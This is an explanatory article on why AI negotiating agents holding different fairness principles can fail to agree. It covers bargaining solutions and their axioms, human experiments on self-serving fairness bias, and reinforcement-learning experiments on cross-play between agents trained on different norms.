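# Bargaining between AI agents that hold different conceptions of fairness

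## What is a bargaining problem, and why can two capable agents fail to agree?

A bargaining problem arises when two parties would both gain from an agreement but rank the possible agreements differently. Buyers and sellers face one over a price, litigants over a settlement, and states over a border. Companies now hand some of these negotiations to AI agents, which are software systems that each act for a person or organisation, called the *principal*. Two AI agents can both seek a deal and follow reasonable ideas of fairness, yet fail to agree because those ideas differ.

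The vocabulary for this comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Suppose a machine is worth 60 to its seller and 100 to a buyer. At the same moment, the seller names the lowest price it will take and the buyer names the highest it will pay. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the machine sells at the seller's price. This is a *game* because it has players, choices for each player, and a *payoff* for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how much the player values the result. A sale at 75 has a payoff of 15 for the seller and 25 for the buyer. If they don't reach an agreement, both get 0, and this pair of payoffs is called the *disagreement point*.

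A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both players naming 75 is a Nash equilibrium, because the seller would lose the sale by asking for more and the buyer would lose it by offering less. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if nothing can improve it for one player without making another worse off. The sale at 75 is Pareto-optimal, but a failed sale is not, since both players would rather have the sale. Sales at 65 and 90 are also Pareto-optimal equilibria, but the seller prefers 90 and the buyer prefers 65. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. *Equilibrium selection* is the question of which equilibrium the players will play, or should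 play.

### Three small games

Stastny and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using three games that differ only in their payoffs. Two players, Row and Column, each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and both care most about attending the same one. Row's payoff comes first in each pair.

| What they choose | Pure coordination | Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
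|---|---|---|---|
| Both Bach | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both Stravinsky | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Different concerts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In a pure coordination game, the players can still go to different concerts, but neither has any reason to hold out for a particular one, so talking briefly beforehand is enough to coordinate.

In the symmetric game, Row prefers Bach and Column prefers Stravinsky. "Symmetric" means that whenever the players can reach the payoffs (a, b), they can also reach (b, a). They can choose a concert by flipping a coin that both can see, going to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. Each player then expects 2.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because a player who goes to the other concert sits alone and gets 0. Game theorists call such a plan a *correlated equilibrium*: each player does best to follow a shared signal as long as the others follow it, as drivers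 do at a traffic light. Without the coin, the only equilibrium that treats the players alike has each of them picking its favourite concert with probability 3/5, independently of the other. They then meet only 48% of the time and expect 1.2 each. With the coin, they always meet and expect equal shares of the maximum total of 5, so neither has grounds to object that the plan is unfair.

The asymmetric game has no such answer. A coin toss gives Row 3 and Column 1.5. Someone who cares about the total will prefer going to Bach every time, which yields 5 rather than the coin's 4.5. Going to Stravinsky every time is better for the worse-off player, since Column gets 2 instead of 1.5. Someone could also defend the coin toss because it maximises the product of the two payoffs. Each position rests on a *fairness principle*, a rule that picks one outcome from a set of feasible payoffs (called a "welfare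 function" or "bargaining solution" in the literature).

Not every demand can be defended as fair. Stastny and colleagues take it as uncontroversial that a fairness principle should pick a Pareto-optimal outcome and be impartial, meaning that it ignores which player is which. Suppose a game has two equilibria, with payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial principle must count (1, 11) as exactly as good as (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). So no such principle prefers (1, 11), and a player who holds out for it is only being selfish. The same test doesn't settle the asymmetric game. Swapping (4, 1) gives (1, 4), which is worse than (2, 2) for one player and better for the other, so impartiality doesn't rule out either concert. When agents act on different fairness principles that are each defensible, they are in *normative disagreement*.

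### What insisting costs, and why a rational agent might do it

Suppose that in the asymmetric game Row goes to Bach and Column goes to Stravinsky. Both get 0. Row was trying to get 4 and would have got 2 by giving way. Column was trying to get 2 and would have got 1 by giving way.

The agents can fail to agree even if neither has miscalculated. Suppose Row thinks Column will choose Bach with probability p. Going to Bach is then worth 4p to Row and going to Stravinsky is worth 2(1 − p), so Bach is the better choice whenever p is above one third. By the same calculation, Column should choose Stravinsky if it thinks the chance of Row giving way is above one third. If each agent puts the chance of the other giving way at 40%, each maximizes its expected payoff by insisting, and both get nothing. Nash equilibrium does not help here because it describes players whose expectations are already consistent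 with each other. DiGiovanni's June 2026 post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, drops the assumption that the agents will find an equilibrium. In its model, one agent may commit to demanding 50% of a resource while the other commits to demanding 70%, and each then falls back on whatever it had planned to do without a deal.

Torges, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, calls this a "mixed-motive coordination problem": two agents have to pick the same Pareto-optimal solution out of many, and they want different ones. He notes that repeating the game can give the players more reason to hold out, since losing a round may be worth it if it gets the other side to give way. The payoffs above show how. Over n rounds, Row earns 2n by giving way at once. If it holds out for k rounds and then wins, it earns 4(n − k), which is more whenever k is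 less than half of n. The same threshold applies to Column. In a game of 100 rounds, either player could rationally go 49 rounds without earning anything if it believed the other would then give way.

### Focal points

People often manage to coordinate without a coin toss. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that they use *focal points*, solutions that stand out for some reason both sides can see. Two army commanders who want to stop short of a battle may both halt at a river, though their orders don't mention it. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews laboratory experiments and finds that focal points help players coordinate, but only when the players want the same thing.

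*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, reports an experiment in which people chose between options labelled X and Y and earned money if they matched. When a match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two random players would match 64% of the time. The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that a match paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, with the label determining who got more. The expected match rate fell to 38%, below the 50% that two private coin tosses would give. It was 46% when the larger payoff was $6 and 47% when it was $10. In a later experiment with a different layout, the decline was more gradual, and the focal cue still helped when the split was 6 to 5 but had almost no effect at 10 to 1. Inequality alone isn't the main cause. When both equilibria favoured the same player, so that payoffs were unequal but the players had no conflict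 over which to choose, people agreed more often than in Bach or Stravinsky, where each player prefers a different equilibrium.

Payoffs can themselves be focal, because an equal split stands out and so does the largest total. In the asymmetric game, these two cues point to different concerts. Isoni and colleagues knew of no clean experiment on that kind of conflict, but older work by the economist Alvin Roth and his co-authors comes close. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, and a ticket could win a bigger prize for one player than for the other. When the prizes differed, the players could have equal tickets or equal expected winnings, but not both. With prizes of $20 and $5, an equal split of tickets gives expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while equal expected winnings require 20 tickets for the player with the $20 prize and 80 for the other. Players tended towards equal expected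 winnings if the one with the smaller prize knew both prizes, and otherwise towards equal tickets.

Talking helps bargainers agree. When pairs of people could see each other's proposals for 90 seconds, they mostly settled on the least unequal of the efficient agreements available. But these people had broadly similar ideas about what equality is for, and we can't assume that of two AI agents from different makers.

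### Agents that never trained together

Stastny and colleagues consider principals who train their agents separately and deploy them without agreeing on norms beforehand. Two companies might each build a negotiator this way. A failed negotiation usually lowers an agent's reward during training, so the agent learns to reach agreement with its training partners. Torges points out that a stranger's agent may not resemble those partners.

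Torges draws an analogy with human upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students usually fall between 42% and 48%, while across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. Studies also tend to find less cooperation when people from different cultures play each other, but Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers would produce the same result.

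Language models show signs of something similar. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's cooperation rate was more closely associated with its developer than with its size or reasoning ability, but the link was loose, since OpenAI's models alone ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. Models differed far less in their success at coordination games. So separate training does produce different dispositions, but it remains unclear whether it produces different views of fair division, since a model's cooperation rate had little bearing on how much it demanded in the bargaining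 games.

### Two other causes of conflict

Normative disagreement is easy to confuse with better-known reasons why deals fail. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off, and gave two main answers. Either states have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they can't credibly promise to keep the bargain. He found a third explanation, that some things can't be divided, less convincing because states can usually add side payments or take turns. Neither main cause applies to the asymmetric game, since both players know all the payoffs and neither gains by leaving once they are at the same concert. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, credible commitments and disclosure can prevent some conflicts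 between advanced AI systems but can't by themselves solve miscoordination. Row and Column could disclose everything they know and still hold different principles of fairness.

### Why more intelligence doesn't settle it

Torges argues that intelligence alone is not enough to guarantee agreement. His example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. He claims that making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed a peaceful outcome. Better reasoning helps an agent work out what to do given what the other side will do. In the asymmetric game, a player does best to go to Bach if the other player goes to Bach, and to Stravinsky if the other player goes to Stravinsky, so the players can reason perfectly and still have no way to decide between the two.

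Even a capable agent may refuse an offer that is better than nothing, because an agent known to accept any offer will receive the worst ones. This gives the agent, or its developer, a reason to commit to refusing offers below some standard of fairness. Training on human examples might also instil such a standard without anybody intending it. When negotiations fail, the parties can often try again, and for a purchasing contract a failed round may do little harm. Torges worries about cases where they can't try again, because the commitments are irrevocable or the weapons too destructive.

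Agreeing on a principle first doesn't remove the conflict, because each principle favours somebody. In the asymmetric game, adopting "maximise the total" means choosing Bach, so Column has the same reason to resist the principle as to resist the concert. Torges describes these as "incompatibility problems all the way down". He accepts that many agents might be reasonable enough to settle on axioms acceptable to both, and claims only that nothing in training guarantees it. His argument seems right, but it shows only that capability isn't sufficient for agreement and doesn't estimate how often capable agents would fail.

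Torges thinks developers are better placed to agree than their agents are, because the developers know less. A developer who can't tell whether its agent will be Row or Column expects a payoff of 2.5 from a rule of always choosing Bach and 2 from a rule of always choosing Stravinsky. The other developer expects the same, so both prefer the Bach rule and there is no bargaining problem. The problem returns as soon as either developer learns which role its agent will have.

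## Which fairness principles are there, and how far apart are their answers?

Stastny and colleagues list four fairness principles that economists commonly discuss: the utilitarian, egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky principles. The concert game offers only two concerts, so a problem with more possible agreements better shows how the principles differ. Suppose two companies' agents, player 1 and player 2, negotiate over a joint project, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. Player 1 could get up to 12 from the project and player 2 up to 6. The agents can reach any pair of payoffs in the four-sided shape with corners (0, 0), (0, 6), (4, 6) and (12, 0), where player 1's payoff comes first, if necessary by drawing lots between deals.

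Player 1 can get up to 4 without reducing what player 2 can get. Beyond that, each extra unit for player 1 reduces player 2's payoff by 0.75. The Pareto-optimal deals therefore lie on the line u2 = 9 − 0.75·u1 between (4, 6) and (12, 0), where u1 and u2 are the two players' payoffs. Economists call this edge the *frontier*.

### Four ways to divide the gains

A player's *gain* is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal. The formulas below use d1 and d2 for the disagreement payoffs, so player 1 gains u1 − d1. Both d1 and d2 are 0 in this example.

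The utilitarian principle picks the deal with the largest sum, u1 + u2. On the frontier the sum is u1 + 9 − 0.75·u1, or 9 + 0.25·u1. It rises with u1, so the principle picks (12, 0). A principal that doesn't know which player its agent will be may favour this rule, just as it would favour always choosing Bach in the concert game. But player 2 gets no more from this deal than from no deal, because the formula leaves out the disagreement point and so doesn't guarantee each player a gain.

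The egalitarian principle gives both players the same gain: u1 − d1 = u2 − d2. Setting both payoffs to u gives u = 9 − 0.75u, so u = 9/1.75 and the outcome is (5.14, 5.14). The rationale is that neither player could have gained anything without the other. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, express this as equal compensation for cooperating, measured in utilities (the quantities that payoffs measure) that can be compared between people. Strict equality can be wasteful. If player 2 could never get more than 3, equal gains would mean (3, 3), even though (8, 3) is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. Stastny and colleagues therefore use a version that maximizes the smaller gain and also requires a Pareto-optimal outcome.

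The Nash principle, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the outcome with the largest product of gains, (u1 − d1)·(u2 − d2). On the frontier this product is 9·u1 − 0.75·u1², which peaks where 9 − 1.5·u1 = 0. That gives u1 = 6 and u2 = 4.5, with a product of 27. One defense of this outcome is that no move along the frontier raises one player's payoff by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Moving from (6, 4.5) to (6.6, 4.05), for example, raises player 1's payoff by 10% and lowers player 2's by 10%. From (7.2, 3.6), by contrast, player 1 could give up 10% of its payoff and raise player 2's by 15%.

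The Kalai-Smorodinsky principle gives both players the same fraction of their best possible gain. Their best possible gains are 12 and 6, so the deal must have the form (12t, 6t). Putting this into the frontier equation gives 6t = 9 − 9t, so t = 0.6. Each player therefore gets 60% of its best possible gain, and the outcome is (7.2, 3.6). Someone might hold this principle because they think a player with more to gain should receive more.

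| Principle | Outcome | Sum of gains | Product of gains | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (12, 0) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (7.2, 3.6) | 10.8 | 25.92 | 3.6 |
| Nash | (6, 4.5) | 10.5 | 27 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian | (5.14, 5.14) | 10.29 | 26.45 | 5.14 |

The total changes little between principles. Even the egalitarian outcome keeps 86% of the largest possible sum. The shares change much more, and player 1's ranges from half of the total to all of it. The utilitarian outcome is so lopsided partly because this frontier is straight, which puts the largest sum at one end. On a curved frontier, the largest sum can lie between the ends.

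Suppose player 1's agent follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle and demands 7.2, while player 2's agent follows the egalitarian principle and demands 5.14. If player 1 gets 7.2, at most 9 − 5.4 = 3.6 remains for player 2, which is 1.54 less than its agent demands. If player 2 gets 5.14, player 1 can also get only 5.14, which is 2.06 less than its agent demands. If both agents insist, both players get 0, so player 1 loses the 5.14 it would have had under player 2's principle, and player 2 loses the 3.6 it would have had under player 1's.

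### The axioms that separate them

Economists compare principles using *axioms*, conditions that a principle should meet in every bargaining problem. All four principles are impartial and can be stated so that they always pick a Pareto-optimal outcome. They differ in which of three further axioms they meet.

*Scale invariance* requires that changing the units of one player's payoffs not change the deal. Suppose we halve all of player 1's numbers, so that the frontier runs from (2, 6) to (6, 0). This halves every product of gains, so the same deal still has the largest product, and the deal that gives player 1 60% of its best gain is also unchanged. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky principles therefore still pick the same deals as before. The utilitarian principle moves from one end of the frontier to the other, because the largest sum is now 8, at (2, 6), which was (4, 6) in the old units.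 The egalitarian principle now picks (3.6, 3.6), which is (7.2, 3.6) in the old units, so player 2 loses 1.54 only because player 1's units changed.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that if some deals become unavailable, but the chosen deal is still there, the choice should stay the same.

*Monotonicity* requires that if new deals become available and all the old ones remain, neither player ends up with less. The utilitarian principle violates this, because a new deal worth 13 to player 2 and nothing to player 1 would have the largest sum, and player 1 would fall from 12 to 0. A weaker version, *individual monotonicity*, applies to a player only if the other player's best possible gain has not changed.

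| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monotonicity | No | Yes | No | Weaker version only |

Stastny and colleagues call the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle monotonic without this qualification, but the next example shows that it can violate full monotonicity. The "yes" for the egalitarian principle applies only to the version that requires strictly equal gains. If player 2's payoff is capped at 3, the version that requires Pareto-optimality selects (8, 3), and removing the cap lowers player 1's payoff to 5.14. Samet and Kalai proved that, given some other weak axioms, egalitarian principles are the only monotonic ones. Their result covers games with any number of players and allows the players' utilities to be weighted differently. Full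 monotonicity therefore requires comparing one player's utility with another's.

### Why Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky cannot both be right

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that four axioms single out their principle. A different but overlapping set singles out Nash's. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, calls a principle *standard* if it is scale-invariant, treats the players symmetrically and never picks an outcome when another would be better for both. Nash's is the only standard principle that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that satisfies individual monotonicity.

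A small change to the feasible set shows the conflict. Suppose the set is at first a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 9) and (12, 0). The triangle is symmetric if we measure payoffs as fractions of each player's best possible gain, so every standard principle must pick the midpoint of its frontier, (6, 4.5). Ruling out all deals that give player 2 more than 6 leaves exactly the joint-project example. The deal (6, 4.5) is still available, so the Nash principle, which satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, still picks it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky principle moves to (7.2, 3.6) because player 2's best possible gain has fallen from 9 to 6.

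Individual monotonicity requires that move. Consider a smaller set with corners (0, 0), (0, 6), (7.2, 3.6) and (12, 0). As fractions of the best gains, its three outer corners are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). This set is also symmetric, so every standard principle must pick (7.2, 3.6). Adding the deals that turn it into the joint-project example leaves the best gains at 12 and 6, so under individual monotonicity neither player may lose. Only (7.2, 3.6) gives player 1 at least 7.2 and player 2 at least 3.6. Individual monotonicity therefore requires (7.2, 3.6) in the same problem where the other axiom requires (6, 4.5), so no standard principle can satisfy both.

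Both principles can give player 1 grounds for complaint, because each can lower player 1's payoff when new deals are added and every old deal is still available. Under the Nash principle, player 1's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6 when the smaller set grows into the joint-project example. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle, it drops from 7.2 to 6 when the cap on player 2's payoff is removed.

The question is whether a deal that nobody proposes should affect what is fair. A defender of Nash can say that player 2 was never going to get 9, so losing that possibility shouldn't leave it with less. A defender of Kalai-Smorodinsky can answer that a concession should be measured against what a player could have had, and player 2 now concedes less by accepting 4.5 than it did before. Both arguments seem reasonable, and the mathematics doesn't show which is right. Some results support the Nash outcome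 as a prediction of what bargainers will do, but they don't show that it is fair.

### Why the disagreement can be sincere

Since no principle satisfies all the axioms, an agent can defend any of the four by pointing to an axiom that a rival principle violates. It can do so without exaggerating its payoffs or making threats to shift the disagreement point.

Disagreement can also come from the payoffs themselves. A player's payoffs describe which deals it prefers and what risks it would take to get them, and doubling them all leaves those preferences unchanged. The players' choices therefore can't show whether player 1's gain of 12 is larger than player 2's gain of 6. As Stastny and colleagues explain, people usually justify scale invariance by assuming that gains can't be compared between players, whereas the utilitarian principle assumes that they can. The egalitarian principle also requires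 these comparisons, because applying it means judging when two gains are equal.

Developers may choose the units in which their AI agents score outcomes. If one developer scores its agent in dollars and another scores its agent from 0 to 1, somebody has to choose an exchange rate before adding the scores or equalising them. Each principal has a stake in that choice, because halving player 1's numbers moved the utilitarian outcome to the other end of the frontier. Using money for both agents gives them a common unit, but a principal could still object that $100 matters more to a small firm than to a large one. The people in Roth's lottery experiments had a similar choice between equal tickets and equal expected winnings.

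### Do people adopt the principle that suits them?

Two agents can hold different principles without making incompatible demands. If player 1 follows the egalitarian principle and asks for 5.14, while player 2 follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and asks for 3.6, both can have what they ask for and something is left over. There are sixteen ways to assign one of the four principles to each player, and the demands exceed what is available in only six of them. In those six, player 1's principle gives player 1 more than player 2's principle would. Differences in principle therefore do more damage if each side tends to hold the one that favours it. (In the concert game any mismatch is costly, because the players have to pick the same concert.)

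People seem to lean toward the fairness principle that favors them. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998) describes an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which participants judged fair pay for someone who had worked 10 hours, given that another person had earned $25 for 7 hours. Participants who imagined being the 10-hour worker gave an average of $35.24, while those who imagined being the 7-hour worker gave an average of $30.29. Equal hourly pay would be $35.71, and equal total pay would be $25. The first group's average was close to equal hourly pay, while the second group's was about halfway between the two principles.

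*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) connected this bias to failed bargaining. Participants negotiated under the threat of a strike that cost both sides money. Their judgments of a fair outcome tended to favor themselves, and pairs with larger biases had longer strikes. This doesn't show that the bias caused the longer strikes, since people who are stubborn for other reasons might also be more biased.

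*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that tested for a causal effect. Participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other played the defendant. Both knew that they had the same material and that a judge had already ruled on the case. Before negotiating, each wrote down what they thought a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed the judge's award, which was $30,560.

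*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a series of experiments in which a plaintiff and a defendant tried to settle a legal case. The defendant started with $10 in real money, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1. The pair had 30 minutes, divided into six periods, and both sides submitted a bid in each period. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. Otherwise each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. A pair that never settled got the judge's award, after each side had paid $25,000 in fees. Participants also earned a $1 bonus if they guessed the judge's award to within $5,000, so they had a reason to guess honestly. Even so, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'.

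In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and two co-authors tested whether the bias caused the failures to settle by changing when people learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the case. Others learned them only after they had read it and written down their judgments, so they couldn't read the evidence in their own role's favour. The experimenters reported that pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often.

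That result has held up only in part. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original study. A Bayesian analysis, which compared how well competing hypotheses fit the old and new data, assigned most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful, because the effect was in the same direction and was fully explained by participants weighing the legal arguments in their own favor. The bias seems able to contribute to impasse, but the evidence doesn't show that its effect is usually large.

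Babcock and colleagues tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students, who bargained over the same case for course credit. In 23 of the pairs, both people first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the other 26. They also spent about half as much on legal fees. The average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses of the award was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others. Across both groups, the gap averaged $6,562 among pairs that settled and $41,800 among the ten that didn't. In earlier work, just telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

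These figures measure the gap between guesses about a judge's ruling, which has a correct answer. A plaintiff who expects a generous judge has a reason to hold out even without a particular view of fairness. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people sincerely read the same facts in their own favour than that they pick a convenient principle. A field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania comes closer to a dispute over principle. Negotiators on both sides named the groups they considered relevant comparisons for a pay deal. Babcock and colleagues report that self-serving bias was related to impasse there too, though Autor cautions that negotiators may have answered strategically and that the study was not an experiment.

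An agent that bargains for someone else may still judge fairness in a self-serving way. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found this among both lawyers and law students representing clients.

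## What happens when agents trained on different fairness principles meet?

Stastny and colleagues ran what appears to be the first experiment on this question and presented it at two workshops in 2021. They trained pairs of agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. They compared *self-play*, where an agent meets the partner it trained with, with *cross-play*, where it meets an agent from a separate training run. Cross-play represents a first meeting between two companies' negotiating agents.

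### Four games

Two of the games have a single cooperative outcome that both players can accept. One is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to betray each other, which game theorists call *defecting*. The other is the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player share a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 for any coin it picks up and loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of its color. If two coins of each color appear and both players take only their own, each earns 2. If they race for every coin and each ends up with one of each color, each gains 2 and loses 2, for a total of 0.

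The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is the asymmetric concert game, which is also repeated. The payoffs are (4, 1) if both players choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky and zero if they choose differently, so neither has an incentive to cheat once they agree on a concert.

Stastny and colleagues added that temptation in a game they call the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. Two coins appear at once. The players can collect the *cooperation coin* only by moving onto it together, and one player benefits from it more than the other. The *disagreement coin* has a color, and only the player of that color can collect it. Always collecting the cooperation coin gives the largest combined reward. Under a principle that also gives weight to equality, the player who benefits less can occasionally take a disagreement coin.

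### Two ways to train the agents

Some agents learned through a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and others published in 2018. An ordinary learning rule adjusts an agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, in whatever direction would raise its payoff if the partner stayed the same. LOLA also takes the partner's learning into account. Let θ1 and θ2 be the parameters of the two policies, and V1 and V2 the players' expected payoffs. Player 1 then changes θ1 by

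δ·∇₁V1 + δη·(∇₂V1)ᵀ·∇₁∇₂V2

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ1 and θ2, and δ and η set the size of the steps. The part before the plus sign is the ordinary update. After it, ∇₁∇₂V2 measures how player 1's parameters alter the partner's next learning step, and ∇₂V1 measures how much that step helps or hurts player 1. In the prisoner's dilemma this favors agents that reward cooperation, since their partners then learn to cooperate. LOLA has no setting for fairness, so the division that a pair arrives at is a by-product of training.

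Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017, does aim at a chosen outcome. Their version always maximized the sum of payoffs, and Stastny and colleagues generalized it to any fairness principle. It works like this:

1. Choose a formula w that expresses a fairness principle, and train a pair of cooperative policies that maximize w.
2. Train a punishment policy that makes the partner's reward as low as possible.
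3. During play, follow the cooperative policy and keep a tally of what the partner gains by departing from it. The gain at each step is the difference between the partner's actual reward and the reward it would have had from the cooperative action.
4. If the tally indicates defection, calculate how long to punish, do so, and then return to cooperating.

The researchers trained some of these agents on the utilitarian principle and others on an *inequity-averse* one, defined as the sum of payoffs minus β times the expected gap between the players' recent rewards. In the concert game, always going to Bach yields a total of 5 and a gap of 3 in each round. If we measure the gap one round at a time, Bach scores 5 − 3β and Stravinsky scores 4, so an inequity-averse pair should choose Stravinsky once β is above one third.

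### Measuring success without choosing a principle

Using total payoff as the measure of success would have built the utilitarian principle into the experiment. Two agents that always meet at Stravinsky get 4 out of a possible 5, so they would seem to fall 20% short even though they coordinated perfectly on an outcome that an egalitarian would choose. An inequity-averse measure would instead give a lower score to a pair that always meets at Bach.

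Stastny and colleagues therefore scored each outcome under every principle they had used in that game and kept the highest result. For a principle w, the result is

(w(outcome) − w(disagreement)) / (w(best outcome) − w(disagreement))

A pair of agents that always meets at Bach scores 5/5 under the utilitarian principle. A pair that always meets at Stravinsky scores 4/5 under that principle but 4/4 under the inequity-averse one. Both pairs therefore get the full score of 1. Agents that go to different concerts get 0.

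The score still depends on which principles go into the set. A pair that split its time evenly between the concerts would satisfy the Nash principle, but it would score below 1 because that principle wasn't in the set.

### How the strangers did

In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents typically also cooperated with agents they had not trained with. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly in cross-play between agents with the same principle and steeply between agents with different ones. LOLA agents failed in cross-play in the concert game because pairs trained in separate runs had learned different Pareto-optimal outcomes.

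The most detailed figures come from tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. Two utilitarian agents from separate runs scored 0.82, and two inequity-averse agents scored 0.95. A utilitarian agent and an inequity-averse agent scored only 0.12, but 0.92 when they swapped roles.

Stastny and colleagues don't explain this difference, but it may follow from the rules of the game. Suppose the player who benefits less from the cooperation coin is inequity-averse and its partner is utilitarian. The inequity-averse player takes disagreement coins as compensation, but its partner's cooperative policy doesn't include taking them. If the principles are swapped, the disadvantaged player is utilitarian and never takes a disagreement coin, even though its partner would allow it, so they have no reason to conflict. Similarly, the fairness principles for dividing the joint project produced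 incompatible demands only when each player held the principle that favored it.

LOLA adds little evidence about this game. Most LOLA agents learned a roughly egalitarian division. For the comparison, the researchers labelled agents "utilitarian" if they were slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome. Mixing the two groups caused little extra failure.

The researchers also discarded some training runs. In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, they dropped LOLA runs in which neither agent became competent at picking up coins. In the concert game, they dropped runs in which agents trained on the utilitarian principle had learned to meet at Stravinsky. Dropping these runs makes sense in an experiment meant to compare principles, but the concert game runs also show that a developer who trains an agent on one principle may get one that follows another.

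### Mistaking another principle for cheating

The tit-for-tat agents failed differently in the two bargaining games. Suppose in the concert game Row's agent goes to Bach and Column's goes to Stravinsky. Column's agent earns 0. Because it gained nothing by departing from Row's plan, Row's agent doesn't punish it. Row's agent has no other response available, so it keeps going to Bach, and both agents earn nothing for the rest of the game.

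In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, an agent earns a reward for taking a disagreement coin. When an inequity-averse agent takes one as its fair share, a utilitarian partner can treat the gain as defection and start punishing it. Stastny and colleagues saw their agents punish partners for actions that served an impartial principle.

Under one definition, a *norm* consists of a set of policies that comply with it, a test for whether a player has departed from them, and a punishment for departing. Two agents can therefore each comply fully with their own norm and still count the other as a violator.

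An appendix shows how badly this can end in a repeated game. Suppose an agent follows its principle until its partner departs from it, then always plays the action that most limits the partner's payoff. This agent is optimal by its own principle, because a partner with the same principle never triggers the punishment. But two such agents with conflicting principles will punish each other forever. In the concert game, Row punishes Column most by going to Bach, which leaves Column at most 1, and Column punishes Row most by going to Stravinsky. They were already making these choices, so both keep getting 0.

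### Agents that can switch principles

Stastny and colleagues propose *norm-adaptive policies*, which can follow different norms depending on what the agent has observed of its partner. They built one by giving the tit-for-tat agent a set of principles instead of one. The agent starts with a principle chosen from the set at random or by preference, and draws again if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only if it detects real defection after checking for a difference in principle, so it doesn't punish a partner merely for having another idea of fairness.

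The random draw matters because if each agent adopted the other's principle, one going to Bach and one going to Stravinsky would switch places and miss each other again. If both choose between the two principles with equal probability in each round until they meet, they match half the time, so on average they fail once before settling.

The table gives the scores in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game for every combination of agents. A "flexible" agent has both principles in its set.

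| One player | Other player utilitarian | Other player inequity-averse | Other player flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

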